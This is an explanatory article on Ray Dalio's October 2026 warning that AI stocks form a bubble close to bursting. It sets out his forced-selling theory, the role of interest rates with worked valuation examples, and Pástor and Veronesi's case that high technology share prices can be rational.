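# Ray Dalio's October 2026 warning that AI is a bubble close to bursting

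## What Dalio said in Singapore

Ray Dalio is an American investor and the founder of Bridgewater Associates, one of the world's largest hedge funds. On Wednesday 7 October 2026, he told a business conference in Singapore that artificial intelligence was a "classic bubble" that would soon begin to burst. Technology companies were by then putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, increasingly with borrowed money, according to Prokerala's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency IANS. The stock market's gains also depended on a small number of technology companies, so a burst would probably hurt many people who didn't think of themselves as AI investors.

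A bubble is a rise in asset prices beyond what the future income from the assets can justify. Nobody knows what AI companies will earn in 2035, so both calling AI a bubble and denying that it is one are forecasts.

### The panel and the remarks

Dalio spoke at the Forbes Global CEO Conference, at the Shangri-La hotel. *Ray Dalio warns AI bubble may burst amid debt and rising rates* (Tan, 2026), in Singapore's Business Times, gives the fullest account. He shared the panel with Jenny Johnson, chief executive of the asset manager Franklin Templeton; Dilhan Pillay, chief executive of Temasek, Singapore's state investor; and Chartsiri Sophonpanich, president of Bangkok Bank. Moira Forbes, an executive vice-president of Forbes Media, moderated. No recording or transcript has turned up, so his wording is known only from press reports, whose quotations differ by a word in places.

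According to Tan, Dalio saw a classic bubble because so much money was in one sector and investors were borrowing more and more to keep buying into it. IANS, however, reports that he was talking about debt that pays for AI investment itself, which would mainly be borrowing by companies that build data centres. He may have meant both. The difference matters because an investor who borrows to buy shares can be forced to sell within days, while a company with a ten-year loan has much longer to repay.

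Dalio then turned to interest rates, where he saw "a lot of pressure from all the supply" for rates to go much higher. He apparently meant the supply of debt. When governments and companies have more bonds to sell, they have to offer buyers a better return. Dalio said that when higher rates start to do damage, that is "the point at which the bubble begins to burst". He said the cycle had not yet reached that point but was approaching it, and added, "I think we're close to that."

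The last "that" refers to the moment when higher rates start to hurt, which is when Dalio expects the bubble to begin bursting. He did not say that it had begun. AsiaOne's *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026), a Reuters story, reports Dalio's view that neither the rise in rates nor the change in circumstances had "yet had a negative effect on other things".

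He also complained that people fail to distinguish wealth from money. In Tan's paraphrase, money is a claim on goods and services, and wealth is the capacity to produce, or the product itself. IANS quotes him as saying, "Everybody says 'I'm worth a billion dollars' but OK, try to spend that." Here wealth means what someone's assets would fetch at current prices, and money means what they can spend, so they have to sell assets to turn one into the other. Dalio said that bubbles usually burst when people want to sell a great deal of wealth at once. He named wealth taxes as one possible cause, presumably because a tax on what people own, rather than what they earn, can force shareholders to sell some shares to pay it. ПРАЙМ's *Классический мыльный пузырь* (2026), in which the Russian news agency relays a Bloomberg report, contains the same argument in translation.

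Dalio's last main point distinguished between "how terrific a technology is and how terrific an investment is". He was not calling AI useless or overhyped as a technology. Two weeks earlier he had described it as among the biggest forces for productivity and also as a bubble with "devastating effects on many people" (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*). A photo caption in Tan's article also quotes him calling diversification, or spreading money over many different assets, "the free lunch".

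No report says that Dalio gave a date or said how far prices would fall. The only indication of timing is the word "close", which could mean weeks or a couple of years for someone who thinks in long cycles. That makes the warning hard to judge as right or wrong, because if shares had kept rising for another six months, he could fairly have said that the bubble was still close to bursting.

### What the headlines added

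Several outlets made Dalio's warning somewhat more specific than he had. The headline on Tan's article used the word "soon", which is a little stronger than Dalio's "close to that", though it also included "may" and kept his mention of rising rates. According to ПРАЙМ's headline, the billionaire foretold the end of the AI cycle, but he was talking about the financial cycle.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Ray Dalio warns the AI bubble is close to bursting* (2026) was based on a one-sentence post by Yahoo Finance. It called interest rates "the pin" and concluded that the next inflation figure would matter more to expensive AI shares than the companies' earnings. That conclusion has some logic, because high inflation tends to push rates up. But Dalio's reported remarks don't mention the next inflation figure, and in Tan's account the rush to turn wealth into money pricks the bubble.

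The Business Index's *Ray Dalio Says the AI Bubble Bursts When Paper Billionaires Try to Cash Out* (2026) focused entirely on that rush. It described a queue at the cashier's window and said that in Dalio's theory, a disappointing earnings call would not be what ends the bubble. The queue fairly illustrates his billion-dollar example. Nothing in the reports of the panel supports the claim about earnings, though, and it fits poorly with his remarks in June, when he tied the popping of bubbles to investors cashing in and mentioned concerns about whether AI companies were profitable.

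Dalio had already said much of this in the June interview with Bloomberg Television. He said then that AI showed signs of a bubble, that it would burst eventually, and that "the pricking is the converting of wealth into money". He repeated the point in August on the podcast *Diary of a CEO*, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*. The new part in Singapore seems to be his judgment that the turning point was near.

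### Dalio's tie to Bridgewater

Dalio no longer runs Bridgewater or speaks for it, though news reports nearly always introduce him as its founder. ThinkAdvisor's *Dalio Sees AI Bubble Bursting as Wealth Is Converted Into Money* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story on the June interview, reported that he sold the last of his stake and left the board in 2025. He was 76 at the time of the interview, and Bloomberg put his fortune at $21.5 billion. The October warning is therefore the opinion of a very experienced private investor, and does not indicate what Bridgewater thinks about AI or how the fund has invested.

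### The mood and the markets that week

Other speakers at the Forbes conference in Singapore were also worried. *‘Biggest paradigm shift since WWII’* (Low, 2026) reports that the hotel owner Ho Kwon Ping, on another panel, counted AI among the causes of what he expected to be the biggest shift in the world since 1945. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told the conference that "no boom is forever" and that the country should seize the AI opportunity before a correction came (*‘No boom is forever’*, CNA, 2026).

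The Milken Institute, an American think tank, also held a conference in Singapore from 7 to 9 October, according to its *Asia Summit 2026* (2026). Dalio appeared there too, in a session listed as *A Conversation with Ray Dalio, Founder, Bridgewater Associates, and Toto Wolff* (Wolff runs the Mercedes Formula 1 team). Reuters covered both conferences in one story, but the bubble remarks come from the Forbes panel. Temasek's chief investment officer made more measured comments at the Milken event. He thought the AI story was strong for the moment but also the market's biggest risk.

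Dalio spoke before the sharp falls in share prices that came later in the month. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 had both reached record highs that week, helped by optimism about technology companies' earnings, IANS reported. Those records must date from the Monday or the Tuesday, because IANS published its report at 12.20 pm Indian time on the Wednesday, several hours before the New York market opened.

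According to Reuters, higher energy prices and repeated bond sell-offs had pushed borrowing costs in major economies to their highest in decades, but investors' faith in AI was holding up the stock market. It is odd for share prices to be at a record when borrowing costs are so high. The arithmetic connecting the two helps explain why, and why Dalio put so much weight on interest rates.

### How interest rates get into share prices

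A share is part ownership of a company. It gives its owner a claim on the company's profits, which the company pays out now or reinvests in the hope of paying out more later. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower promises fixed payments, and the bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer earns at the current price.

Bond prices and yields move in opposite directions. If a bond pays $5 a year forever, someone who buys it for $100 earns 5%. If too many of these bonds are for sale and the price drops to $80, the next buyer still gets $5 a year and so earns 6.25%. When yields rise, owners of existing bonds lose money, and anyone who wants to borrow has to offer the higher rate.

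Shares promise nothing fixed, so investors want a better return from them than from a safe government bond. The yearly return they require is the discount rate. It starts from the bond yield and adds something for risk, and it converts future income into a value today: at a discount rate of 8%, $1.08 due in a year is worth $1 now. For a company whose payouts grow at a steady pace for ever, the whole calculation shrinks to one line:

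price = next year's payout / (r − g)

Here r is the discount rate and g is the payout's yearly growth rate. If the payout is $1, r is 8% and g is 4%, the price is $1 / (0.08 − 0.04), or $25.

The formula only adds up the payouts one by one. The first dollar, a year away, is worth 92.6 cents today. The second payout is $1.04, two years away, and is worth 89.2 cents. Each one after that is worth about 96.3% of the one before, and an endless series that shrinks in this way has a finite sum, here $25. Less than a third of it, about $7.90, comes from the first ten years. The rest depends on what happens after that, which is why small changes in r or g move the price so much:

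| Discount rate (r) | g = 3% | g = 4% | g = 5% | g = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $25.00 | $33.33 | $50.00 | $100.00 |
| 8% | $20.00 | $25.00 | $33.33 | $50.00 |
| 9% | $16.67 | $20.00 | $25.00 | $33.33 |

Suppose bond yields rise by one percentage point and take the discount rate from 8% to 9%. The share with 4% growth falls from $25 to $20, a loss of a fifth, though nothing about the company has changed. The share with 6% growth falls from $50 to $33.33, a loss of a third. Investors value AI companies largely for profits they expect many years from now, so these shares should be especially sensitive to rates. A company that has to pay more interest on its borrowing also has less left for its shareholders.

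Higher rates don't necessarily lower share prices, though. If r and g both rise by a point, the price stays at $25. Record share prices and very high yields could both make sense if investors have raised their hopes for growth enough to cancel the higher discount rate. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, in effect defended a high g in an interview summarized in BNN Bloomberg's copy of *Existential threats join bubble fears as AI mood sobers at Singapore forums* (2026). He didn't see a bubble, at least not yet, because AI models were already good enough to drive real economic activity, and that activity was growing with use.

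The table also helps interpret Dalio's line about terrific technologies and terrific investments. Buyers who expect 6% growth for ever would pay $50 for the share at a discount rate of 8%. If the company does well but its long-run growth turns out to be 5%, the share was worth only $33.33 when they bought it. They overpaid by half, even though the technology worked and profits grew every year.

The formula is a simplification. No company grows at one rate forever, the formula breaks down when g reaches r, and many AI companies make losses and pay out nothing. It also leaves out Dalio's point about wealth and money. The price in the formula depends on a company's income and the return investors require, not on whether its owners need cash. Dalio thinks that need can bring prices down by itself.

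## How Dalio thinks bubbles burst

Dalio gave his fullest account of how bubbles burst in an essay he posted on X on 20 November 2025, almost a year before his Singapore warning. He argues that a bubble bursts when "the money flowing into the asset begins to dry up", as Business Today's *‘Watch out for a burst’* (2025) quotes him, and the asset's owners have to sell, most often to repay debts. The Wealth Advisor quotes the essay, in which he denies that bubbles burst because "people wake up one morning" and decide that profits will never justify the price. It can take decades to find out whether an investment has earned enough, so that discovery is a poor explanation for a sudden crash.

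Dalio had worked out most of this theory in his books on debt crises, well before the AI boom. It would apply equally to Japanese property in the 1980s.

### From easy credit to forced selling

Dalio wrote in *Principles For Navigating Big Debt Crises* (2018) that bubbles usually start with a good reason for prices to rise. Interest rates are low, profits are growing, and companies really are worth more than before. People then assume prices will keep rising. In the June 2026 interview, Dalio said that companies can't spend exactly the right amount on new technology, Bloomberg reported. They either "spend a ton of money" to win market share or spend too little and lose it. Each company may therefore be acting sensibly while the industry as a whole spends too much.

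Rising share prices then let shareholders borrow more against the same shares, because lenders consider the value of what borrowers own as well as their income. Shareholders use the loans to buy more shares, which pushes prices up again. Their debts grow faster than the incomes they need to repay them. Dalio gives the example of someone who earns $50,000 a year and can borrow another $10,000 a year. That person can spend $60,000 a year for a while, but must later live on $40,000 a year for just as long, even ignoring interest.

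The essay, translated in full in Wallstreetcn's *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst"* (2025), explains why buying on credit matters so much. Someone who buys shares with savings has to give up something else, and selling it tends to lower its price, whereas someone who borrows gives up nothing at the time. In the late 1920s, Americans borrowed to buy shares, the shares rose, and the gains drew in more borrowers.

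Meanwhile, paper wealth grows faster than money. Dalio often describes a start-up that sells $50 million of its shares at a price that values the whole company at $1 billion. Its founder may now be a billionaire, though only $50 million has changed hands. IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio Says US Facing Worse Than a Recession* quotes him as saying in an interview that "nobody would pay a billion dollars" for all the shares together. The essay compared the value of American shares with the money supply from 1900 to 2024. According to Business Today, the ratio had passed 400%, higher than in 1929, 2000 or 2021.

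Then something makes people need cash. Usually interest rates rise, which makes loans more expensive and new credit harder to get, but a large tax bill or a nervous lender could also leave people needing cash. In Dalio's average of past debt crises, central banks raised rates fastest about five months before the stock market peaked.

After that, selling leads to more selling. Dalio gives the example of an investor with $100 of assets, half of them paid for with a loan. If the assets lose 30%, the investor has $70 of assets and still owes $50, so their net worth has fallen 60%, from $50 to $20. If the lender requires that the loan never exceed half the value of the assets, the investor must now sell $30 of assets to repay part of the loan. That sale pushes prices down further.

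People who have lost money also spend less, which hurts company profits and gives other shareholders a reason to sell. In Dalio's theory, then, disappointing profits mostly come after the bubble has started to burst. He thinks psychology plays a smaller part than most people suppose. He wrote in the 2018 book that if everyone forgot the crash overnight, debtors would still owe too much relative to the money coming in.

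### A worked example

Suppose a company has 1 billion shares priced at $100 each, for a market value of $100 billion. An investor then buys 1 million shares at $110 each, paying $110 million. Brokers now value everyone's shares at $110, so the company is worth $110 billion on paper. The trade has added $10 billion of paper wealth but no new cash, because the $110 million went from the buyer to the seller.

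This makes creating wealth look a little too easy. If many owners of the other 999 million shares had thought a share was worth only $100, they would have tried to sell at $110 too, and the price would have fallen back. So a price that lasts in a busy market depends on the owners who chose not to sell as well as on the buyer. That is a good reason to trust a listed company's share price more than a start-up's valuation, because a start-up's owners often can't easily sell.

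Now suppose the owners of 5% of the company need cash. Their 50 million shares are worth $5.5 billion at the latest price, which came from a trade one-fiftieth that size.

Dalio (2025), in *How Countries Go Broke*, calculates the new price by dividing the total amount buyers spend by the quantity sellers sell. If buyers still had only $110 million to spend on the 50 million shares, the price would be $2.20. Nobody expects it to fall that far, because bargain hunters would start buying long before then. The rule is true of every completed trade by definition, but we can't use it to predict a price without knowing how much more people will spend as the shares get cheaper. Dalio tries to work that out by studying the motives of the biggest buyers and sellers.

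Researchers have tried to measure it. For a single company, Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, found that each dollar of buying adds roughly one dollar to the company's market value. Gabaix and Koijen (2020), in *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations*, looked at money moving into the stock market as a whole and found an effect of about five dollars. If selling works the same way in reverse, the results for the example are:

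| Value lost per dollar of selling | Share price afterwards | Paper wealth lost | Further shares that borrowers must sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $110.00 | none | none |
| $1 | $104.50 | $5.5 billion | 5.3 million |
| $5 | $82.50 | $27.5 billion | 33.3 million |

The last column adds borrowing. It assumes that other investors own another 10% of the company, that they borrowed half the money to buy it when the price was $110, and that their lenders won't let the loans exceed half the value of the shares. If the price drops to $104.50, these investors have to sell about a tenth as many shares as the original sellers did, and the selling soon fades. If it drops to $82.50, they have to sell two-thirds as many. That sale lowers the price again, which could force more sales until some borrowers have nothing left.

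The one-dollar estimate is the better guide for a single company in trouble, because investors can sell other shares to buy that company's. The five-dollar estimate applies when people are getting out of shares altogether. The effect of a rush out of AI companies would probably fall between the two, because they make up a large part of the market. Both estimates are averages, and panic selling could well have a larger effect.

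### Every seller has a buyer

An obvious objection to this account is that selling shares doesn't change the total number of shares or the amount of cash. When the owners in the example sell their 50 million shares, the buyers pay them a little more than $5 billion. Dalio's phrase about money flowing into an asset is misleading here, because the money goes to the seller rather than staying in the share.

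That doesn't stop the price from falling, though. Every share must always have an owner, so shareholders can't all sell at once. If they want to hold fewer shares than exist, the price has to fall until someone is willing to hold the rest.

The disagreement is about how far selling moves prices. According to the efficient-market hypothesis, which Chicago Booth calls the conventional wisdom, prices reflect what assets are fundamentally worth. A sale that reveals nothing new about a company should then hardly move its share price, because other investors would buy at even a small discount. Many people seem to believe this. CXO Advisory reports that in two informal surveys before Gabaix and Koijen published their paper, the median answer was that putting money into the stock market has no effect on its total value.

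Gabaix and Koijen answer that much of the money in the market belongs to funds that have little freedom to buy shares when they look cheap. A simple example shows how that could produce a five-to-one effect. In it, funds own every share, and each fund holds $80 in shares and $20 in bonds because its rules require it to keep 80% in shares. Investors withdraw $1 from each fund. Each fund sells $1 of bonds to pay them, which leaves $80 in shares and $19 in bonds. Shares are now more than 80% of the total, so each fund tries to sell 80 cents' worth. But all the other funds are trying to sell too, and none of them is allowed to buy.

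The price has to fall until each fund's shares are worth $76, which satisfies the rules because it is 80% of $95. An attempt to sell 80 cents' worth of shares has wiped out $4 of value, or $5 for every dollar of attempted sales. Real markets also have hedge funds and private investors who can buy whenever they like, but Gabaix and Koijen's estimates still ranged from $3 to $8 per dollar, according to CXO Advisory.

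Research by Samuel Hartzmark and David Solomon, which Chicago Booth describes, also supports Dalio's view that prices can move because of cash alone. Using data from 1926 to 2020, they found that the American stock market tended to rise more on days when companies paid out more in dividends, as shareholders put the cash back into shares. Investors normally know the payment dates in advance, so the payments themselves shouldn't be news. Shareholders' reinvestment of cash also helps explain why a wave of selling need not go on forever.

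But prices can also fall with hardly any selling. *A Bound on Price Impact and Disagreement* (van der Beck, Bretscher and Fu, 2025) starts from the fact that prices swing widely even though investors change their holdings fairly little. One explanation is that small trades move prices a lot, which would fit Dalio's view. The other is that investors largely agree with each other. If everyone learned overnight that a company's main product didn't work, its shares could open 40% lower without any owner needing cash. Dalio is too quick to rule out this kind of crash. A need for cash can bring prices down, but so can lower expectations of profits, and investors can lower their expectations long before the profits are known.

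A forced sale does the least damage when buyers understand the reason for it. An owner who sells to pay a tax bill isn't reacting to bad news, and if everyone knows the bill is coming, buyers can prepare. Rich owners may be able to borrow against their shares instead of selling, and a company with spare cash can buy back its own shares.

The effect also depends on what the sellers do with the money. If they pay tax, the government spends it, and whoever receives it may invest some of it. If they repay a bank, the money disappears, because the repayment cancels both the loan and the deposit used to pay it off. Dalio makes a similar point when he writes that "most of what people think is money is really credit". His mechanism is therefore strongest when the sellers are in debt. The central bank can replace the missing money, and Dalio thinks central banks always do so in the end, making money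 worth less.

### Shares are not debts

Dalio built this theory to explain debt crises, and it fits shares less well. If borrowers owe far more money than they can raise, some lenders won't be paid, whatever anyone believes about the future. But companies don't owe shareholders fixed payments, so an investor who bought shares without borrowing doesn't have to sell even if they lose half their value.

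For the same reason, the 400% ratio doesn't mean there are four promises for every dollar available to keep them. The essay compares the rush to turn wealth into money with a run on a bank, but a bank has to repay its depositors in full or fail, while shareholders who want to leave can sell at a lower price. The comparison does work for shareholders who have borrowed, and for funds that have told their investors they can withdraw at any time.

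The ratio may still help predict future returns. The essay's charts compared it with shareholders' returns over the following ten years, and Business Today reports that readings as stretched as today's came before poor decades. If that pattern held, shares would return a low or middling single-digit percentage a year, and close to nothing or less after inflation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because 1900 to 2024 contains only twelve separate decades and the worst readings cluster around a few famous bubbles. A decade of poor returns can also happen without a crash.

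The theory also does not predict when a bubble will burst. Fortune (2026) noted in June that Dalio treats a bubble's formation and its bursting as separate events. On the day he published the essay, he told CNBC that "a lot can go up before the bubble bursts" (Roytburg, 2025, *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns the latest market boom is …*).

Dalio also lists many possible causes. His essay mentioned debt payments, tighter credit and wealth taxes. By August 2026 he was naming rising interest rates and a large supply of new shares. Because every sale of shares turns wealth into money, almost any crash will seem to confirm his theory afterwards. A fairer test is whether there were signs beforehand that particular owners would soon have to sell, or that buyers would soon need a great deal of cash.

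### New shares and early investors

"There's almost nothing that's easier to produce than stock," Dalio said on the August podcast, as Lichtenberg reported. The essay makes a somewhat different argument. In a boom, a company may issue shares just because the price is high, even if it doesn't need the money. Investors have to pay for the new shares, and if they sell other shares to do so, they put downward pressure on the prices of those shares. Owen Lamont of Acadian Asset Management also counts a surge in share issuance as a sign of a bubble.

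Companies issued a lot of new shares in 2026. In June, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, held the largest initial public offering (IPO) in history. Lichtenberg places it in the same wave of share sales as the planned IPOs of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a listing that could come as early as October, at a value close to $1 trillion. OpenAI had also filed, and some analysts thought it would be worth more than that, but its listing had already slipped from late 2026 towards 2027, which delayed some of the new supply of shares.

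If a company worth $1 trillion sold 5% of itself in an IPO, buyers would need $50 billion. If they raised all of it by selling other shares, the rest of the market would lose $250 billion on the five-dollar estimate. American shares are worth tens of trillions of dollars, so the loss would be less than 1% of their value, and a single IPO of this size shouldn't burst a bubble by itself.

SpaceX's experience supports the same conclusion. Its shares had fallen below their IPO price by early August, yet the main American indices reached records in October. Those records would be hard to explain if the biggest IPO ever had drained the market of cash. It seems more likely that the first buyers paid too much for SpaceX. The rating agency S&P expected that, through 2029, the company would spend more cash than it brought in.

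Existing shareholders in these companies could eventually sell far more shares than the companies do. Founders, employees and early investors usually have to agree not to sell for some months after an IPO, a restriction known as a lock-up. Lock-ups commonly last six months, though terms vary and some end in stages. A six-month lock-up that began in June would end in December, two months after Dalio's warning, and one that began in October would end in April 2027.

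In the example of the $1 trillion company, the existing owners still hold $950 billion of shares after the IPO. If they sold a tenth of them, buyers would need $95 billion, nearly twice as much as for the IPO. An employee whose savings are all in the company might sell to buy a house, and venture capital funds eventually have to return money to their own investors. But buyers know when a lock-up ends and can offer less for the shares beforehand, which means much of the fall in price may happen before then or not at all. Most of these owners could also wait to sell.

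Sales by executives are hard to interpret for the same reason. Executives often sell to pay tax or spread their risks, even when they expect the price to rise. Their sales would support Dalio's argument much better if they were selling to repay loans. Withdrawals from funds are closer to what he has in mind, because a fund that runs short of cash has to sell assets whatever the price.

Lichtenberg also retells a story from the podcast about a friend of Dalio's who runs an AI company. The friend expected a downturn and was raising hundreds of millions of dollars to buy struggling competitors during it. Dalio offered this as an example of how companies use a boom to raise money. The fundraising adds to the supply of shares now, but it also means that at least one buyer will have cash when others need to sell, which should make a crash a little milder.

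### Wealth taxes

Dalio argues that the wealth gap leads to selling by creating political pressure for wealth taxes. He says the richest 10% of American households own about two-thirds of the country's wealth and 90% of its shares, while the bottom 60% own about 5% of each. He thinks heavily indebted governments can't easily borrow more, raise ordinary taxes or cut spending, so voters will push them to tax wealth.

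Dalio put American household wealth at about $150 trillion, with less than $5 trillion of it in cash or deposits. He wrote that a yearly tax of 1–2% would require at least $1–2 trillion in cash, but 1–2% of $150 trillion is $1.5–3 trillion. His figure fits a tax on only the richest 10%, who own about $100 trillion by his numbers. A tax that size could plausibly do what he fears, especially if it came every year and few people could borrow to pay it.

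The tax that California was considering when he wrote was much narrower. Roytburg reported that it would have been a one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth. A billionaire who owned only shares and couldn't borrow would have to sell about 5% of them, or a little more to cover tax on the sale. If such billionaires owned a fifth of the company in the worked example, they would sell 1% of its shares, and the price would fall by about 1%, or 5% on the harsher estimate. That would be unpleasant for other shareholders, particularly in companies where the founder still owns a large stake, but it would be far from a crash unless borrowers then had to sell too.

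Dalio also thinks that wealth taxes are difficult to run, that rich people would move away, and that governments would use the money less productively than investors do. He has a personal interest too, since he is a billionaire and would presumably have to pay a national wealth tax. He said he would prefer a tax of perhaps 5–10% on gains that people haven't yet cashed in. That is odd, because he warns in the same essay that taxing such gains would make forced selling especially severe.

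The wealth gap may also help keep share prices up. *The Inequality Multiplier* (Hyland and Khemka, 2025) models an American economy in which rich households save more of their income than others do. When more of the country's income goes to them, more money goes into shares, and prices rise by more than the amount invested. Growing debt also pushes share prices higher in the model, a mechanism Dalio would recognise. Inequality could therefore feed a boom for years before leading to a tax that ended it.

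Dalio seemed to expect the political trouble later. In June he called the time between the November 2026 midterms and the next presidential election "a particularly vulnerable period", partly because political conflict would affect taxes (*AI Bubble Will Burst Eventually Says Bridgewater's Ray Dalio*, 2026, a partial transcript of the Bloomberg interview). On that timetable, when he spoke in Singapore, wealth taxes were mainly a risk for 2027 and 2028.

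Borrowing could force investors to sell much sooner, because a broker that has lent them money to buy shares can demand it back without waiting for an election. Investors already owed their brokers a record $1.2 trillion on such loans in November 2025, according to Roytburg.

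## Pástor's case that high prices can be rational

A week after Dalio spoke in Singapore, a columnist in the Czech business paper e15 contrasted his warning with the work of Ľuboš Pástor, a finance professor at the University of Chicago. Pástor has argued since the early 2000s that investors can rationally pay very high prices for shares in new technology companies because nobody knows how fast those companies will grow.

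### The lecture in Prague

Dominik Stroukal wrote in his e15 column of 14 October 2026, *AI firmy jsou ziskové. Skutečné riziko se skrývá v dluhu* ("AI firms are profitable. The real risk is hidden in debt"), that it was too simple to call the AI boom a classic bubble. He wrote that Pástor had recently lectured on the subject in Prague at the invitation of the Czech National Bank and had explained high share prices as a possible rational response to huge uncertainty about future productivity.

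Stroukal probably meant a talk at a conference on 6 October. The Czech National Bank's programme, *New Challenges in Central Banking Conference* (2026), lists Pástor as the keynote speaker. Dalio gave his warning the next day, so Pástor can't have been answering it if this was the lecture. He could have mentioned Dalio's earlier remarks, but the programme gives no title for the talk, and no recording or text of it has turned up. There is no sign that either man has responded to the other.

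Stroukal also made the disagreement between Dalio and Pástor look more direct than it was. In his summary, Dalio thinks investors expect unreasonably high profits. Pástor's theory is relevant to that claim, but according to the press reports from Singapore, Dalio talked about interest rates, borrowing and the need for cash.

It is also unclear who is warning about debt. e15's short description for search engines credits the warning to Pástor. The summary at the top of the column says, without naming a source, that companies increasingly borrow to invest in AI, which could hurt banks and credit funds if something goes wrong. This may well be Stroukal's own view. The argument about rational uncertainty is certainly Pástor's, since he and Pietro Veronesi, also at Chicago, developed it in three papers published in 2003, 2006 and 2009.

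### Why uncertainty makes a share worth more

Suppose a share will pay $1 next year, the discount rate is 8% and growth is certain to be 4%. The valuation formula gives a price of $25. Now suppose investors think growth is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. The average is still 4%, but the share is worth $16.67 if growth is slow and $50 if it is fast. An investor who weights the two values equally would pay $33.33, a third more than before.

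The price goes up because growth compounds. Slow growth would take $8.33 off the $25, whereas fast growth would add $25. A wider range of possible growth rates makes the difference larger:

| Equally likely growth rates | Value if growth is slow | Value if growth is fast | Price today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% for certain | $25.00 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 3% or 5% | $20.00 | $33.33 | $26.67 |
| 2% or 6% | $16.67 | $50.00 | $33.33 |
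| 1% or 7% | $14.29 | $100.00 | $57.14 |

The last column follows from a short formula. Let d be the discount rate minus average growth, and let s be the distance of each possible growth rate from the average. The two possible values are 1/(d + s) and 1/(d − s), and their average is:

price = next year's payout × d / (d² − s²)

With d at 4% and s at 2%, that is 0.04 / (0.0016 − 0.0004), or $33.33.

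Suppose investors then learn that growth will be 2%. The price halves, from $33.33 to $16.67. On a chart this would look like a bubble bursting, but the buyers had made a fair bet, because the price had been equally likely to rise to $50.

A fairly priced share can even be more likely to fall than to rise. If growth rates of 2%, 4% and 6% are equally likely, the share is worth $30.56. If growth then turns out to be 4%, the average investors expected, the price drops to $25. The price falls in two of the three cases and rises by 64% in the third.

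Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg column on the three papers, has a more extreme example. At a discount rate of 10%, a share with certain growth of 5% is worth $20, while one with an even chance of 1% or 9% growth is worth $55.56. If the odds of slow growth then rise from 50% to 60%, the price drops 16%, to $46.67. Because a modest change of opinion can move the price this much, rational investors in a company with very uncertain growth should expect large price swings. Pástor and Veronesi's own calculations start from book value (what a company owns minus what it owes) because fast-growing technology companies often pay no dividends.

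The theory gives Dalio another reason to worry about interest rates. A rise from 8% to 9% cuts the price of the share with certain growth of 4% by 20%, but the price of the one with growth of either 2% or 6% falls by 29%, from $33.33 to $23.81.

### The Nasdaq at its peak

The Nasdaq, an American stock exchange that lists many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and then crashed. In *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?*, Pástor and Veronesi (2006) answered "not necessarily". They used the peak prices to calculate how uncertain investors must have been about future profitability to pay them.

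Such a calculation nearly always produces some answer, so they also needed a reason to believe it. Their reason was that the same amount of uncertainty would make prices jump about as much as Nasdaq prices did. The abstract of the 2004 working version of *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* calls the uncertainty "high but plausible" and says it matters most when the equity premium is low, that is, when investors ask for little extra return for holding shares instead of safe bonds. The formula above has the same property, because a lower premium makes d smaller.

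Pástor and Veronesi attributed the crash to bad news about profits. The profitability of Nasdaq companies fell more in 2000 and 2001 than it ever had before, and investors lowered their hopes for growth. Dalio instead puts the need for cash first and most of the disappointing profits later. The fact that profits and prices fell together doesn't show which caused the other, but it makes it hard to argue that a shortage of cash was the only cause.

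### When the whole economy adopts a technology

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi tried to explain why share prices often fall even when a new technology succeeds. The paper later won the Ross Prize, a $75,000 award for research in financial economics. FARFE's *Press Release Announcing the Ninth Ross Prize* suggested that the same pattern of boom and decline might be emerging in AI shares.

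In the model, an old technology produces nearly everything, and a few small companies try out a new one. Nobody knows whether the new technology is better, and at the start it is as likely to lower productivity as to raise it. People watch how the small companies do and keep revising their estimate. They can then convert the whole economy to the new technology, which costs something and can't be undone. Converting on the first day would add risk with no expected gain, whereas experimenting is free. So they wait, and convert only if the expected gain in productivity is at least:

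−log(1 − κ) / A + ½ (γ − 1) A σ²

The first term covers the cost of conversion, which uses up a fraction κ of the economy's capital. A is a little less than the number of years left to benefit. The second term is a penalty for risk, where σ² measures how uncertain people still are about the gain and γ measures how much they dislike risk. Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model with its standard settings, in which conversion uses up 10% of capital and the old technology produces about 12% of the value of its capital each year. With these settings, people convert in year eight if they expect the new technology to add about four percentage points.

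Share prices depend on how many companies would suffer if the technology disappointed. At first, only a few small ones would, so investors who own many different shares would barely notice and don't demand a higher return for the risk. Once the whole economy seems likely to depend on the technology, a disappointment would hurt almost every company at once, and owning many different shares would no longer help much. Investors then demand a higher return, which raises the discount rate.

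The one-line valuation formula shows how good news might lower a price. Suppose early successes raise a share's expected growth from 4% to 5%, while the discount rate stays at 8%. The price rises from $25 to $33.33. Further successes then raise expected growth to 5.5%, but they also make adoption almost certain, which raises the discount rate to 10%. The price falls to $22.22.

Investors in the model never expect such a fall. They earn a fair return on average, counting technologies that never become widely used, such as airships. The boom and bust appears only in hindsight, in the technologies that did take over. If the model is right, anyone who studies the great technological revolutions will find what look like bubbles but will struggle to use them to predict the next one.

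### Railways and the internet

Pástor and Veronesi tested the model on American share prices from 1830 to 1861, when railways spread, and from 1992 to 2005, when the internet did. They date the internet's wide adoption to 2002. The Nasdaq had risen and fallen much more than the older exchanges, and both reached their lowest point that year. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq's volatility (how much its prices swing) tripled, and the older exchanges' doubled. The Nasdaq's beta (how strongly its shares move with the whole market) also doubled, as the model predicts if the internet was becoming a risk to the whole economy. American productivity growth sped up sharply after 2002.

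The key year for the railways is 1857, soon after they began to expand west of the Mississippi. Share prices fell before and during that year, and railway shares fell the most. The railways' beta rose sharply during the 1850s and dropped right after 1857.

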